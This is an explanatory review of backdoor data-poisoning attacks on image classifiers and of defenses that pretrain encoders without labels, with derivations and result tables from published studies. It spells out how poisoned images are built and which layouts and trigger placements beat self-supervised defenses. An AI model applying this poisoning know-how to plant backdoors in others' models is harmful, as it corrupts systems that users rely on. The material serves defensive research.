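# Learning features without labels to stop backdoors from poisoned training data

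## Backdoor poisoning and the idea of training without labels first

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Otherwise, the attacker can tamper with the data that someone else will train the model on, which is called data poisoning. Much of the research uses image classifiers, which learn from labeled pictures to sort new ones into a fixed list of classes. People who train them often get the pictures from third parties, because collecting and labeling tens of thousands in-house takes time and money.

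In the most common kind of poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to a picture and gives it a false label. In one family of defenses, the defender first trains most of the network on the pictures without labels, so that at this stage it cannot learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's class. The defender then reintroduces the labels and eventually relies on the ones that look trustworthy.

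### One image through the BadNets attack

The standard example of backdoor poisoning comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a version of it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

Suppose the picture shows a truck. The attacker overwrites a 2×2 square of pixels in one corner with a fixed pattern. The picture is 32×32 pixels, so this changes only 4 of its 1,024 pixels, and the truck is as easy to recognize as before. The attacker then changes the label from "truck" to "cat" and returns the picture to the training set. Huang and colleagues poisoned 2,500 pictures this way, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Each class originally had 5,000 pictures, so about a third of the pictures labeled "cat" now carry the patch, and no pictures with other labels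 do.

Next the victim trains a network in the ordinary way. Training goes through the pictures repeatedly and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. The truck in a poisoned picture doesn't help the network predict the label "cat", since thousands of other trucks are still labeled "truck". The patch does help, and the network learns it easily because it appears with the label "cat" in all 2,500 cases and always looks the same and sits in the same place.

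At test time the attacker stamps the same patch on a new picture, such as one of a ship, and the network outputs "cat". Without a defense, the network that Huang and colleagues trained classified 94.92% of ordinary test pictures correctly and assigned every patched picture to the target class.

Gu and colleagues reasoned that one could build a backdoor out of two networks, one that does the normal job and one that checks for the trigger and overrides the first. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to fit both jobs into the weights of a single network, and an ordinary network has room for them. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they found filters in the first layer that respond to the trigger. In a traffic-sign detector, they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on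 a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labeled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Testing a backdoored model on clean pictures gives the victim little warning. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers on traffic signs (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful user might have noticed.

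### What the attacker and the defender can do

In *BadNets*, the user outsources training to the attacker, who can change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand. A defense that operates during training is no use here, because the attacker would have to run it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data and can only add a few samples. About 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition set of around 600,000 pictures were enough to create a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

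Defenses that start without labels assume this data-only setting. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the attacker can modify the training set at will but nothing else, such as the model's structure or loss function. This attacker is stronger than the one in the setting of Chen and colleagues because it can see and alter the whole set. The defender controls all of the training but has no reason to trust the data and has no separate set of pictures known to be clean. The defender succeeds if the trained model does not assign triggered pictures to the target class and still classifies ordinary pictures well.

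Some defenses use more trusted data. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes ASD, a method that starts from 10 trusted pictures per class, or 100 on CIFAR-10. The paper also describes a variant that takes the trusted pictures from a different dataset. Two older methods, which repair a model after training, use much more. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, and neural attention distillation (NAD) retrains the backdoored model to imitate a copy of itself that was trained further on clean data. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, both get 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 pictures on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues give the same amount to Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it.

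Decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD) needs no trusted pictures. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) lists it among the defenses that require no clean reference data, along with anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and D-ST. ABL isolates the samples that the network fits suspiciously fast and later trains the network to unlearn them. D-ST sorts the training set into clean, poisoned and suspicious parts before it trains the encoder. ASD and NAD do use trusted pictures, so tables that compare them with DBD compare methods that started with different information.

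### Terms and measures

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on pictures from other classes and relabels them as the target class, as with the truck. Huang and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, call this a "poison-label" attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only pictures that belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. Clean-label attacks are harder to notice because a person who compares pictures with labels finds nothing wrong, but they also fail more often.

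The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger. Papers on clean-label attacks often report the share of the target class instead, and the two are easy to confuse. For example, Huang and colleagues poison 25% of the target class on CIFAR-10, which is 2.5% of the training set.

Two numbers measure the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test pictures without a trigger (some papers say "benign accuracy"). The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Write f for the classifier, T for the operation that adds the trigger, t for the target class and y for a picture's true class. Then

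ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ].

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), gives the formula without the condition after the bar. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would then score 10%, because a tenth of the triggered pictures really are cats. Chen and colleagues were stricter in another way and counted a prediction only when the model gave it a probability above 0.85. A difference in definition alone can produce a gap of a few points between two papers' results.

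An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the picture. A small classifying layer then turns the vector into a class. A linear probe is a single linear classifying layer trained on the features of a frozen encoder, meaning one whose weights no longer change.

Self-supervised training fits an encoder on images without labels, using a task built from the images themselves. A typical task is to produce similar feature vectors for two randomly altered copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors for different images. Semi-supervised training uses a labeled pool and an unlabeled pool together. The model learns from the given labels in the labeled pool and usually from its own current guesses, called pseudo-labels, in the unlabeled pool.

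### The standard attacks and test sets

Four dirty-label attacks turn up in nearly all the experiments on these defenses:

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the picture. On larger pictures, Huang and colleagues use a 32×32 Apple logo in place of the 2×2 square.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint second image k into the whole picture x by the formula α·k + (1 − α)·x. The usual choice is a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, with α = 0.1.
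- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the whole picture slightly with one fixed, smooth warp and adds no new content. Human inspectors misjudged 28% of the pictures in a test of this trigger, and fewer than 8% for each of four other triggers.
- The input-aware attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each picture. A trigger made for one picture mostly fails on another: on CIFAR-10 the backdoored model still gave the right class to 88% of pictures that carried somebody else's trigger.

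Nguyen and Tran designed both of their attacks for an attacker who controls training, so the data-only versions are adaptations. For the input-aware attack, Gao and colleagues first ran the original procedure to obtain the trigger generator, then used the generator to prepare poisoned pictures in advance.

WaNet needed more changes. The original attack includes a "noise mode", which adds pictures with random warps and correct labels so that the network reacts only to the one chosen warp. Huang and colleagues kept this mode on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet pictures, the original warping grid was too coarse, and the attack reached an ASR of only 6.87%. A much finer grid raised the ASR to 96.22% with the noise mode off, but only to 31.72% with it on. Huang and colleagues chose the ImageNet settings because they made the attack work, so the WaNet that defenses face there differs a good deal from the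 published attack.

Three test sets recur, here with the sizes that Gao and colleagues report:

| Test set | Contents | Classes | Picture size | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32×32 | 39,209 | 12,630 |
| ImageNet subset | photographs from a much larger collection | 30 | 224×224 | 38,859 | 1,500 |

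The ImageNet subset is less standard than the other two datasets. Both groups chose their subset at random to save computing time. Huang and colleagues report 38,939 training pictures and Gao and colleagues report 38,859, so they probably did not use the same thirty classes, and their ImageNet results are not strictly comparable. The test set is also small, with one percentage point of clean accuracy equal to 15 pictures.

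### The three stages of DBD

DBD, the model for most of what follows, splits ordinary training into three parts. First, the defender removes all the labels and trains the encoder on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method of the kind described above. Second, the defender freezes the encoder and trains only the classifying layer, using all the labels, for ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The defender then keeps the labels of the half of the samples with the smallest losses, expecting a truck labeled "cat" to have a larger loss and fall in the other half. Third, the defender removes the labels of that other half and fine-tunes the entire network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method. After every epoch of fine-tuning, the defender ranks the samples by loss again and chooses a new labeled half. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned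 Dataset Separation* (2025) describes DBD and ASD as training a clean model without relying on labels that may be compromised. This slightly overstates the case for DBD, because its classifying layer trains on every label, including the false ones.

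## Why a dirty-label backdoor depends on the false label

DBD's label-free first stage makes sense only if the backdoor comes from the labels. The truck example suggests it does, since the patch helps the network only to predict the label "cat".

### A linear model of the attack

Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022) worked out this argument for a linear classifier in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*. Such a model has a list of weights w_c for each class c, with one weight per pixel value. It scores a picture x for class c by multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding the results, f_c(x) = w_c · x, and predicts the class with the highest score.

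Suppose that the trigger adds a fixed pattern Δx to the picture. Suppose also that training succeeds, so that on every training picture the score for the given label, true or false, beats every other score by at least a margin τ > 0. For a triggered truck with the label "cat", this means

(w_cat − w_truck) · (x + Δx) ≥ τ.

Without the trigger, the same picture should still count as a truck. If it does so by the same margin, then

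(w_truck − w_cat) · x ≥ τ.

Adding the two lines removes the truck:

(w_cat − w_truck) · Δx ≥ 2τ.

The trigger alone therefore moves the score toward "cat" by at least twice the minimum margin τ. If τ is 1 and the model prefers "truck" to "cat" by 1.5 on a new picture, adding the trigger puts "cat" ahead by at least 0.5. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker takes pictures from every class except the target, so the same holds for ships, frogs and the other classes. They conclude, "loosely" as they put it, that the model ties the trigger to the target class more strongly than it ties a truck's normal features to "truck".

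These inequalities describe the weights after training, and a single training step shows how the weights get there. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a step on a picture x with label y changes the weights by

w_y ← w_y + η(1 − p_y)x, and w_c ← w_c − ηp_c x for every other class c,

where η is the step size and p_c is the probability that the model currently gives to class c. A triggered truck labeled "cat" therefore adds a bit of truck and a bit of trigger to the "cat" weights. Thousands of ordinary trucks, correctly labeled, keep subtracting the truck part again. Nothing subtracts the trigger part, because every picture that contains the trigger has the label "cat". If the triggered pictures kept their true labels, each would add the trigger to the weights of its own class, and none of the nine classes would gain an edge over the other eight.

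Self-supervised training has no "cat" weights to update. SimCLR trains the encoder only to identify which two altered copies come from the same picture, so a triggered truck and a triggered ship have no shared label that would give them similar features.

The derivation has gaps. The second inequality is an assumption because the clean version of a poisoned truck is no longer in the training set, though the other trucks make it a reasonable one. An additive trigger describes Blended fairly well. It is less accurate for a patch that overwrites pixels, since the change then depends on the original pixels, and it does not fit WaNet's warp at all. For deep networks, Wang and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions of a picture that most influence the network's decision. On a triggered test picture, the heat is on the trigger and the network does not use the rest of the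 picture. This agrees with the linear analysis, but the evidence is a single picture.

### Counting the labels on CIFAR-10

At the 5% poisoning rate from the truck example, an attacker who draws the 2,500 pictures evenly from the nine classes other than "cat" takes about 278 from each. All 2,500 pictures with the trigger have the label "cat". Of the 5,000 trucks, about 278 (5.6%) have that label, and the other 4,722 have the label "truck".

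Whether the false label wins depends on which pictures the network treats as similar. Suppose the defender labels each picture by a vote of its nearest neighbors. Wang and colleagues used a neighborhood half the size of a class, or 2,500 neighbors on CIFAR-10. If the encoder places a triggered truck among the other trucks, about 139 of those neighbors are labeled "cat" and about 2,361 "truck". Even if every other mislabeled truck were in the neighborhood, "truck" would win by 2,223 votes to 277. If the encoder instead groups all the triggered pictures together, 2,499 neighbors are labeled "cat" and the vote confirms the false label.

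The majority is hard to overturn with poison spread evenly across the classes. At a 20% poisoning rate, 1,111 trucks, or 22% of the class, would have the wrong label, and false labels would reach half of each class only at a rate of 45%. But an attacker who took all the poisoned pictures from the trucks would need only 2,500, a rate of 5%, to mislabel half of them and bring the vote close to a tie.

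In practice the neighbors are not all of one class, because encoders place some trucks near cars and some cats near dogs. Wang and colleagues poisoned 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and used such a vote on SimCLR features as the filtering step of a method that also corrects labels. The vote disagreed with the labels of 96.8% of the poisoned pictures, missing about 32. It also disagreed with about 11% of the clean labels, or roughly 5,400 pictures, so most of the pictures it flagged were clean.

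The defense also needs features that group pictures by what they show, and training without labels does not guarantee them. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an auto-encoder, a network that learns to compress a picture and rebuild it, the features mostly did not group pictures this way. The neighbors' vote still caught 94.7% of the triggered pictures but accepted only 22.31% of the clean ones.

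### The two premises

The count relies on the encoder placing a triggered truck among trucks and on the triggered picture having a false label. The first condition requires that the encoder not learn the trigger as a strong feature. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that it won't, because the trigger is small compared with the picture. But an attacker can work against this by poisoning the unlabeled data with self-supervised training in mind, which is one of the two scenarios *DEFUSE* (2026) considers. The second condition fails in a clean-label attack, where the triggered pictures really are cats, so neighbors labeled "cat" match the correct label and don't reveal the attack.

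### Features learned with and without labels

Huang and colleagues compared feature spaces learned with and without labels. They poisoned one copy of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and another with the label-consistent attack. In this clean-label attack, the attacker slightly distorts pictures of the target class to make their normal content harder for a network to use, then adds the trigger. On each poisoned set, they trained one ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 200 epochs with the labels and another for 1,000 epochs with SimCLR, which uses no labels. They plotted the feature vectors with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbors close.

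Supervised training put the triggered pictures in a separate cluster under both attacks. With BadNets, trucks, ships and frogs with the patch ended up next to each other and away from their own classes. SimCLR put the triggered pictures near pictures of their true class. The false label is therefore the most common one among a triggered picture's neighbors after supervised training, but not after SimCLR.

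This evidence is visual, and t-SNE can exaggerate or hide gaps between groups. Huang and colleagues also drew all of the triggered samples in the supervised maps but only 30% of them in the SimCLR maps, which alone would make a cluster look thinner there. Wang and colleagues' neighbor vote is better evidence because it measures how often the true class surrounds a triggered picture.

The label-consistent result is harder to interpret. All the triggered pictures in that attack are cats, so features that followed the true class would group them with the other cats. Huang and colleagues describe them in one part of their paper as lying near their true class and in another as scattered over different areas. They attribute the scattering to the distortion, which makes a cat look to a network like a member of some other class. If that is right, the attack fails here because of the distortion, and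 the false-label argument does not explain the failure.

### Replacing the encoder with a supervised one

A more direct test is to keep everything in DBD except the label-free training. Huang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. They trained the encoder with the labels and left the later stages as they were. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Attack | No defense | DBD with a supervised encoder | Full DBD |
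|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Blended | 98.25 | 99.93 | 1.73 |
| WaNet | 98.64 | 98.40 | 0.39 |
| Label-consistent | 99.19 | 98.50 | 0.34 |

With the supervised encoder, the two later stages had no measurable effect on the backdoor. The feature maps suggest that this is because the triggered pictures form their own cluster, which a linear layer can label "cat" with hardly any loss. The selection step then keeps those labels as trustworthy because their losses are small.

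Huang and colleagues also ran the reverse case, in which false labels reach the classifying layer but never the encoder. They froze the SimCLR encoder and fitted an ordinary linear layer on all the labels, with no further training. The attack success rate was between 5% and 12% across the four attacks. So false labels do little damage when they can affect only a linear layer on top of features learned without them.

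The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, because SimCLR also alters the pictures much more strongly than ordinary training does. It uses random resized crops, color distortion and blur, while ordinary training in these experiments used milder changes such as small crops and flips. Huang and colleagues credit both the strong alterations, which damage the trigger, and the missing labels, which cut its link to the target class, but their ablation removes both differences at once.

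Gao and colleagues provide some evidence that helps separate the effect of removing the labels from the effect of strong alteration. They tested a defense that keeps the labels and relies on strong alteration alone, using CutMix, which cuts a rectangle out of one training picture, pastes it into another and mixes the two labels in proportion. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed between 99.3% and 100% for all five dirty-label attacks they tried. CutMix is a different alteration from those in SimCLR, so this is not a clean control. But it shows that heavy alteration can fail completely when the false labels remain, so alteration is unlikely to explain the whole effect in DBD.

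### Shifting every label by one

Most of these experiments use a single target class, and the linear analysis depends on that. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker labels each triggered picture as the next class in the list, so a triggered ship is labeled "truck", and the last class wraps around to the first. The trigger then indicates a shift to the next class rather than one particular class, so the network has to recognize both the ship and the trigger to predict the attacker's label.

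A linear classifier cannot learn this from a fixed additive trigger. With the ten classes numbered from 0 to 9, the same two inequalities as before require (w_{i+1} − w_i) · Δx ≥ 2τ for every class i, where class 10 means class 0. When these ten inequalities are added, each weight vector appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave 0 ≥ 20τ, which is impossible. A deep network can learn the attack because it can combine the trigger with the picture's content. There is little evidence on what it learns, but *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), which proposes a different defense, suggests that the trigger feature becomes part of every class.

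The argument from false labels also holds when the attack has more than one target class. Poisoning 5% of the training pictures, drawn evenly from all ten classes, mislabels 250 of the 5,000 in each class, and their correctly labeled neighbors still outvote them. Gao and colleagues ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with the input-aware attack's triggers. It succeeded on 89.6% of triggered test pictures without a defense and on 0.2% with DBD. Clean accuracy was 91.6% with DBD, compared with 94.2% without a defense.

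### Triggers that differ from picture to picture

The count doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, either. Mislabeled trucks are just as rare among trucks if each one has its own pattern. Several results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues tested an attack that draws each trigger from a distribution of patterns, and DBD held its success rate to 0.4% with 92.4% clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues tested the sample-specific backdoor attack (SSBA), in which a network hides a slightly different pattern in every picture. DBD reduced its success rate from 100% to 0.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 83.2%.

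The input-aware attack with a single target class is the exception, and a bad one. In the same 2023 re-runs by Gao and colleagues, its success rate under DBD was:

| Dataset | No defense | DBD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 99.6% | 0% |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 99.6% | 2.5% |

Gao and colleagues blame DBD's second stage, because it fits the classifying layer to the false labels too. This can only be part of the explanation. The encoder is frozen at that point, so the layer can connect the trigger to the target class only if the encoder's features already distinguish pictures that have a trigger. If they do, SimCLR learned something about these triggers without labels.

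The all-to-all result fits this reading. The dataset and type of trigger were the same, but DBD stopped the attack almost entirely when the labels shifted by one. If the encoder turns these varied triggers into roughly the same shift in its feature vectors, a linear layer on top could learn "shifted means cat" but, for the reason given above, not "shifted means the next class". This is an inference from two numbers, and it doesn't explain why DBD stopped the single-target version on the ImageNet subset and on faces.

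## What self-supervised pretraining learns from triggered images

DBD needs an encoder that, after training without labels, represents an image of a truck with a trigger similarly to images of other trucks. This can fail, as it did for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, where a linear layer on the frozen encoder still learned the backdoor. Whether an encoder picks up a trigger depends on the training task, how well the trigger survives random alterations, and which images carry it.

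### The SimCLR loss

SimCLR takes a batch of N pictures and alters each one twice at random, which gives 2N views. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 pictures, so 1,024 views. Each alteration crops, recolors and blurs the picture at random and sometimes flips it. The encoder turns view i into a feature vector z_i. If views i and j come from the same picture, the loss for i is

L(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ].

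Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. The sum runs over the 1,023 views other than i.

The fraction can be read as the probability of picking view j as the one, among the 1,023 other views, that comes from the same picture as view i. An encoder that cannot tell views apart gives them all the same probability, so the loss is log 1,023, or about 6.9. Training lowers the loss by making z_i more similar to z_j and less similar to the other 1,022 vectors. The loss does not use class labels, so it pushes a truck away from other trucks as well as from frogs. Trucks still tend to end up near one another because the features that remain after cropping and recoloring, such as the shape of a cab, are often ones that trucks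 share.

Two views of a triggered picture can share the patch as well as the picture's content. At the 5% poisoning rate of the truck example, about 26 of the 511 other pictures in a batch are triggered, which gives about 51 views. An encoder that detected only the patch would narrow the choice for a triggered truck from 1,023 views to about 52. With a small temperature, its loss would drop to about log 52, or 4. To lower the loss further, the encoder has to tell the triggered truck from the triggered ships and frogs, and the patch doesn't help with that. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the patch would leave only about six candidates, but the encoder would see a tenth as many triggered pictures.

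This arithmetic applies to SimCLR. MoCo v2, a related method, compares each view with a long queue of stored feature vectors instead of the current batch. BYOL and SimSiam pull the two views of a picture together without pushing other pictures away. Papers often call all four methods "contrastive", and they all reward an encoder for finding whatever two views of a picture share.

### When both views contain the trigger

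Suppose a patch survives one random crop with probability p. The two crops are independent, so both views contain the patch with probability p², exactly one does with probability 2p(1 − p), and neither does with probability (1 − p)².

p depends heavily on the position of the patch. A 16×16 crop of a 32×32 picture can take 17 positions in each direction, or 289 in all. Only one of them contains a 2×2 patch in a given corner, but 225 contain one in the center. So p is 0.3% for the corner and 78% for the center, and p² is about 0.001% and 61%. Real crops vary in size, and large ones contain the corner more often, so the actual gap is smaller.

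A pattern spread over the whole picture survives almost every crop, so p is close to 1. But the two views show different parts of it, such as Hello Kitty's ear in one and her bow in the other, and the encoder has to learn to match them. Color distortion and blur also damage a faint pattern more than a solid patch.

Huang and colleagues' results with a linear layer on a frozen SimCLR encoder provide a rough check of the crop argument. The attack success rate was 5.2% for BadNets and 5.9% for the label-consistent attack, which both use a small patch. It was 9.5% for WaNet and 12.2% for Blended, which change the whole picture. This order fits the argument, but the gaps are small, and a classifier with about 82% clean accuracy also mistakes some ordinary pictures for cats.

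Cropping can't fully explain why DBD stops BadNets. When Huang and colleagues moved the patch to the center of the picture, where most crops would keep it, the full defense held the attack success rate to 0.5%, compared with 0.5% to 1.4% when the patch was in the corners. DBD's later stages may have helped in all these cases. But BadNets also puts its patch on pictures from nine classes, including trucks, ships and frogs, so the patch doesn't go with any one kind of picture.

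### Putting the patch on one class only

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, removed that obstacle by putting the patch only on pictures of the target class. In their scenario, the attacker publishes these pictures on the web and waits for somebody to collect them for pretraining. The attacker does not control the training or need to know the network or its settings.

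They tested this on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 1,300 training pictures in each. The trigger was a 50×50 square of random colors, covering about 5% of the picture's area. They pasted it at random positions on half the pictures of one class, the target class, which came to about 650 pictures, or 0.5% of the training set. After pretraining, they fitted a linear probe on 1% of the training pictures, with correct labels and no triggers, so any link between the trigger and the target class had to come from the encoder.

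They then put the trigger on every test picture and counted false positives, meaning pictures from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. With 99 other classes and 50 test pictures in each, the maximum is 4,950. These are averages over ten pairs of a target class and a trigger:

| Pretraining method | Clean accuracy of poisoned model | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Share of 4,950 |
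|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 | 16.8% |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 | 1.2% |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 | 1.3% |

MSF is a relative of BYOL that also pulls a picture's features toward those of its nearest neighbors. Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of a picture in order, and RotNet trains one to predict how far a picture has been rotated. These older methods don't compare two views, and the attack barely works on them, but their features are so poor that few people would want to use them.

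Results varied widely around these averages. With BYOL, the count ranged from 289 when the target was a vacuum cleaner to 3,682 when it was a gas mask. Each target had its own trigger, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the class and how much from the patch. With MoCo v2, the count also depended strongly on the poisoning rate. It rose to 1,683 at 1%, where every picture of the target class carried the patch, but at 0.05% it was almost the same as for a clean encoder.

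The attack depends mainly on the p² cases, in which both views contain the patch. When Saha and colleagues forced the patch into only one view, false positives fell from 461 to 52, so the attack does not work mainly by pulling "Rottweiler with patch" toward "Rottweiler without patch". They suggest that a rigid patch is an easy feature for matching two views because it looks nearly the same in both, so the encoder learns to detect the patch well. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder also places it near Rottweilers.

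A later re-run supports the crop argument. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with the patch at random positions and then always in the lower right corner. Random positions gave attack success rates of 33.2% with SimCLR, 46.2% with BYOL and 53.1% with SimSiam. The fixed corner gave 10.5%, 11.2% and 10.7%, about chance level for ten classes.

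### How strong the patch attack is

Two other groups repeated the attack on ImageNet-100 at the same 0.5% poisoning rate. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, needed it as a test for their defense. Chen, Gui and colleagues, in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, used it in 2025 as a baseline for a stronger attack. The results differ a great deal:

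| Experiment | MoCo v2: clean accuracy | MoCo v2: attack success | BYOL: clean accuracy | BYOL: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | 50.1% | 9.3% | 61.6% | 29.1% |
| Tejankar and colleagues | 50.0% | 14.2% | 66.5% | 42.0% |
| Chen, Gui and colleagues | 67.9% | 50.9% | 80.3% | 70.2% |

The higher clean accuracy in the last row suggests that the encoders were better trained or the probes had more labels. Chen, Gui and colleagues also normalized the feature vectors before fitting the linear layer. Whatever the cause, the more accurate classifiers were more vulnerable, so the low rates in the first experiment may not hold with stronger features.

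Chen, Gui and colleagues also trained supervised models on the same poisoned images with their correct labels. On ImageNet-100, the attack success rate was 24.8% for the supervised model, lower than for any of the four label-free methods they tested. On CIFAR-10, it was 80.9% for the supervised model and 40% to 69% for the label-free methods. Training without labels therefore does not by itself protect against a trigger that appears only in the target class.

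### Representing the trigger and linking it to a class

A backdoor in a classifier on top of a frozen encoder needs two things. The encoder has to represent the trigger, which means that its features differ in some consistent way when the trigger is present. The classifier also has to link that difference to the target class. The cases so far differ in how this happens:

| Case | Does the encoder represent the trigger? | Where would the link come from? | Attack success |
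|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets on CIFAR-10, linear layer fitted on all labels | Weakly, if at all | False labels of the classifier's training pictures | 5% |
| Input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, full DBD | Apparently yes | False labels of the classifier's training pictures | 100% |
| Patch on half of one class, linear layer fitted on clean labels | Yes | Pretraining | 9% to 70% |

The patch attack is dangerous because pretraining teaches the model both to recognize the trigger and to associate it with the target class. The classifier is therefore backdoored even if the defender later trains it on clean labels.

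In a dirty-label attack, pretraining can only teach the encoder to detect the trigger, because the trigger is on pictures of many classes. Saha and colleagues tested something close to this by putting the patch on a random 5% of ImageNet-100, about 6,500 pictures. With MoCo v2, accuracy on patched test pictures was 41.7%, against 46.6% for a clean encoder. They attribute the small drop to the patch having no strong tie to any one class, but they report only accuracy, not which classes the model assigned to the misclassified pictures.

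The five triggers in that experiment had different effects. One lowered accuracy on patched pictures from 46.5% to 30.6%, and another left it unchanged. So some patches did change the encoder's features considerably. The linear probe was trained only on clean pictures, so it could not learn to link that change to a label. In DBD, the classifying layer also trains on the triggered pictures with their false labels, so a feature of this kind could be enough for a backdoor. The experiment did not test this.

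### Noisy alignment

The patch attack relies partly on chance to link the patch to the target class, here the Rottweiler. The encoder has to learn both from the same pictures, and at test time the patch has to affect the features more than the rest of the picture does. Chen, Gui and colleagues argue that a panda picture with the patch is often not classified as a Rottweiler because the panda still dominates the features.

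They start from an idealized attacker who controls the training and can add a term to the loss. The term pulls the features v of any triggered picture toward the features u of a picture from the target class. Split v into a part of length α along u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it. The cosine similarity is then

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²).

The similarity rises when α grows or the remainder shrinks. With α fixed at 0.6, cutting the remainder's length from 0.8 to 0.3 raises the similarity from 0.6 to 0.89. For the panda image, the remainder is mostly panda, so the strongest attack teaches the encoder to ignore the panda when the trigger is there.

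An attacker who can only supply pictures gets close to this by exploiting the random crops. In each poisoned picture, the attacker puts an image from the target class, such as a dog, beside an unrelated image with the trigger in its center. Sometimes one crop falls entirely on the dog, and the other falls on the unrelated half and includes the trigger. SimCLR and similar methods train the encoder to give the two crops similar features because they come from the same picture. The trigger is the only thing in the second crop that recurs across the poisoned pictures, so the encoder learns to associate the trigger with dogs, whatever surrounds it.

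For the attack to work, one crop must contain the trigger and stay inside the unrelated half, while the other stays inside the dog half. Chen, Gui and colleagues derive the layout that makes this most likely. For a left-right arrangement, the canvas should be exactly two pictures wide and one picture high, with no border, and the trigger should sit in the middle of its half. The attacker doesn't need to know which network or pretraining method the victim uses.

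This seems to conflict with the experiment in which adding a patch to only one view had almost no effect. That was probably because both views showed a Rottweiler, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. In a composite, the triggered view contains no dog, so the encoder can't match the views that way.

With about 650 poisoned pictures in ImageNet-100, the attack success rates were:

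| Attack | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on one class | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| BLTO | 45.1% | 77.6% | 31.6% | 51.0% |
| Noisy alignment | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |

BLTO, an earlier attack, trains a network to generate the trigger. Its triggers closely resemble the target class, so on CIFAR-10 they fooled even clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time. Much of its success therefore doesn't come from a backdoor. After correcting for this, Chen, Gui and colleagues ranked it below noisy alignment in every comparison.

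On CIFAR-10, noisy alignment succeeded on 73% to 86% of triggered images. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.5% for both datasets, but it also reports about 2,500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10, which is 5% of that training set, so these success rates were probably measured at the higher rate.

A defender who knows about the attack can stop it by changing how images are cropped. When Chen, Gui and colleagues required a minimum crop ratio of 0.8, the attack success rate fell from 82.3% to 0.5%. Accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%, and to 36.1% with no random cropping. This confirms that the attack works through the crops, but the encoder also needs them to learn useful features.

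### Triggers that people cannot see

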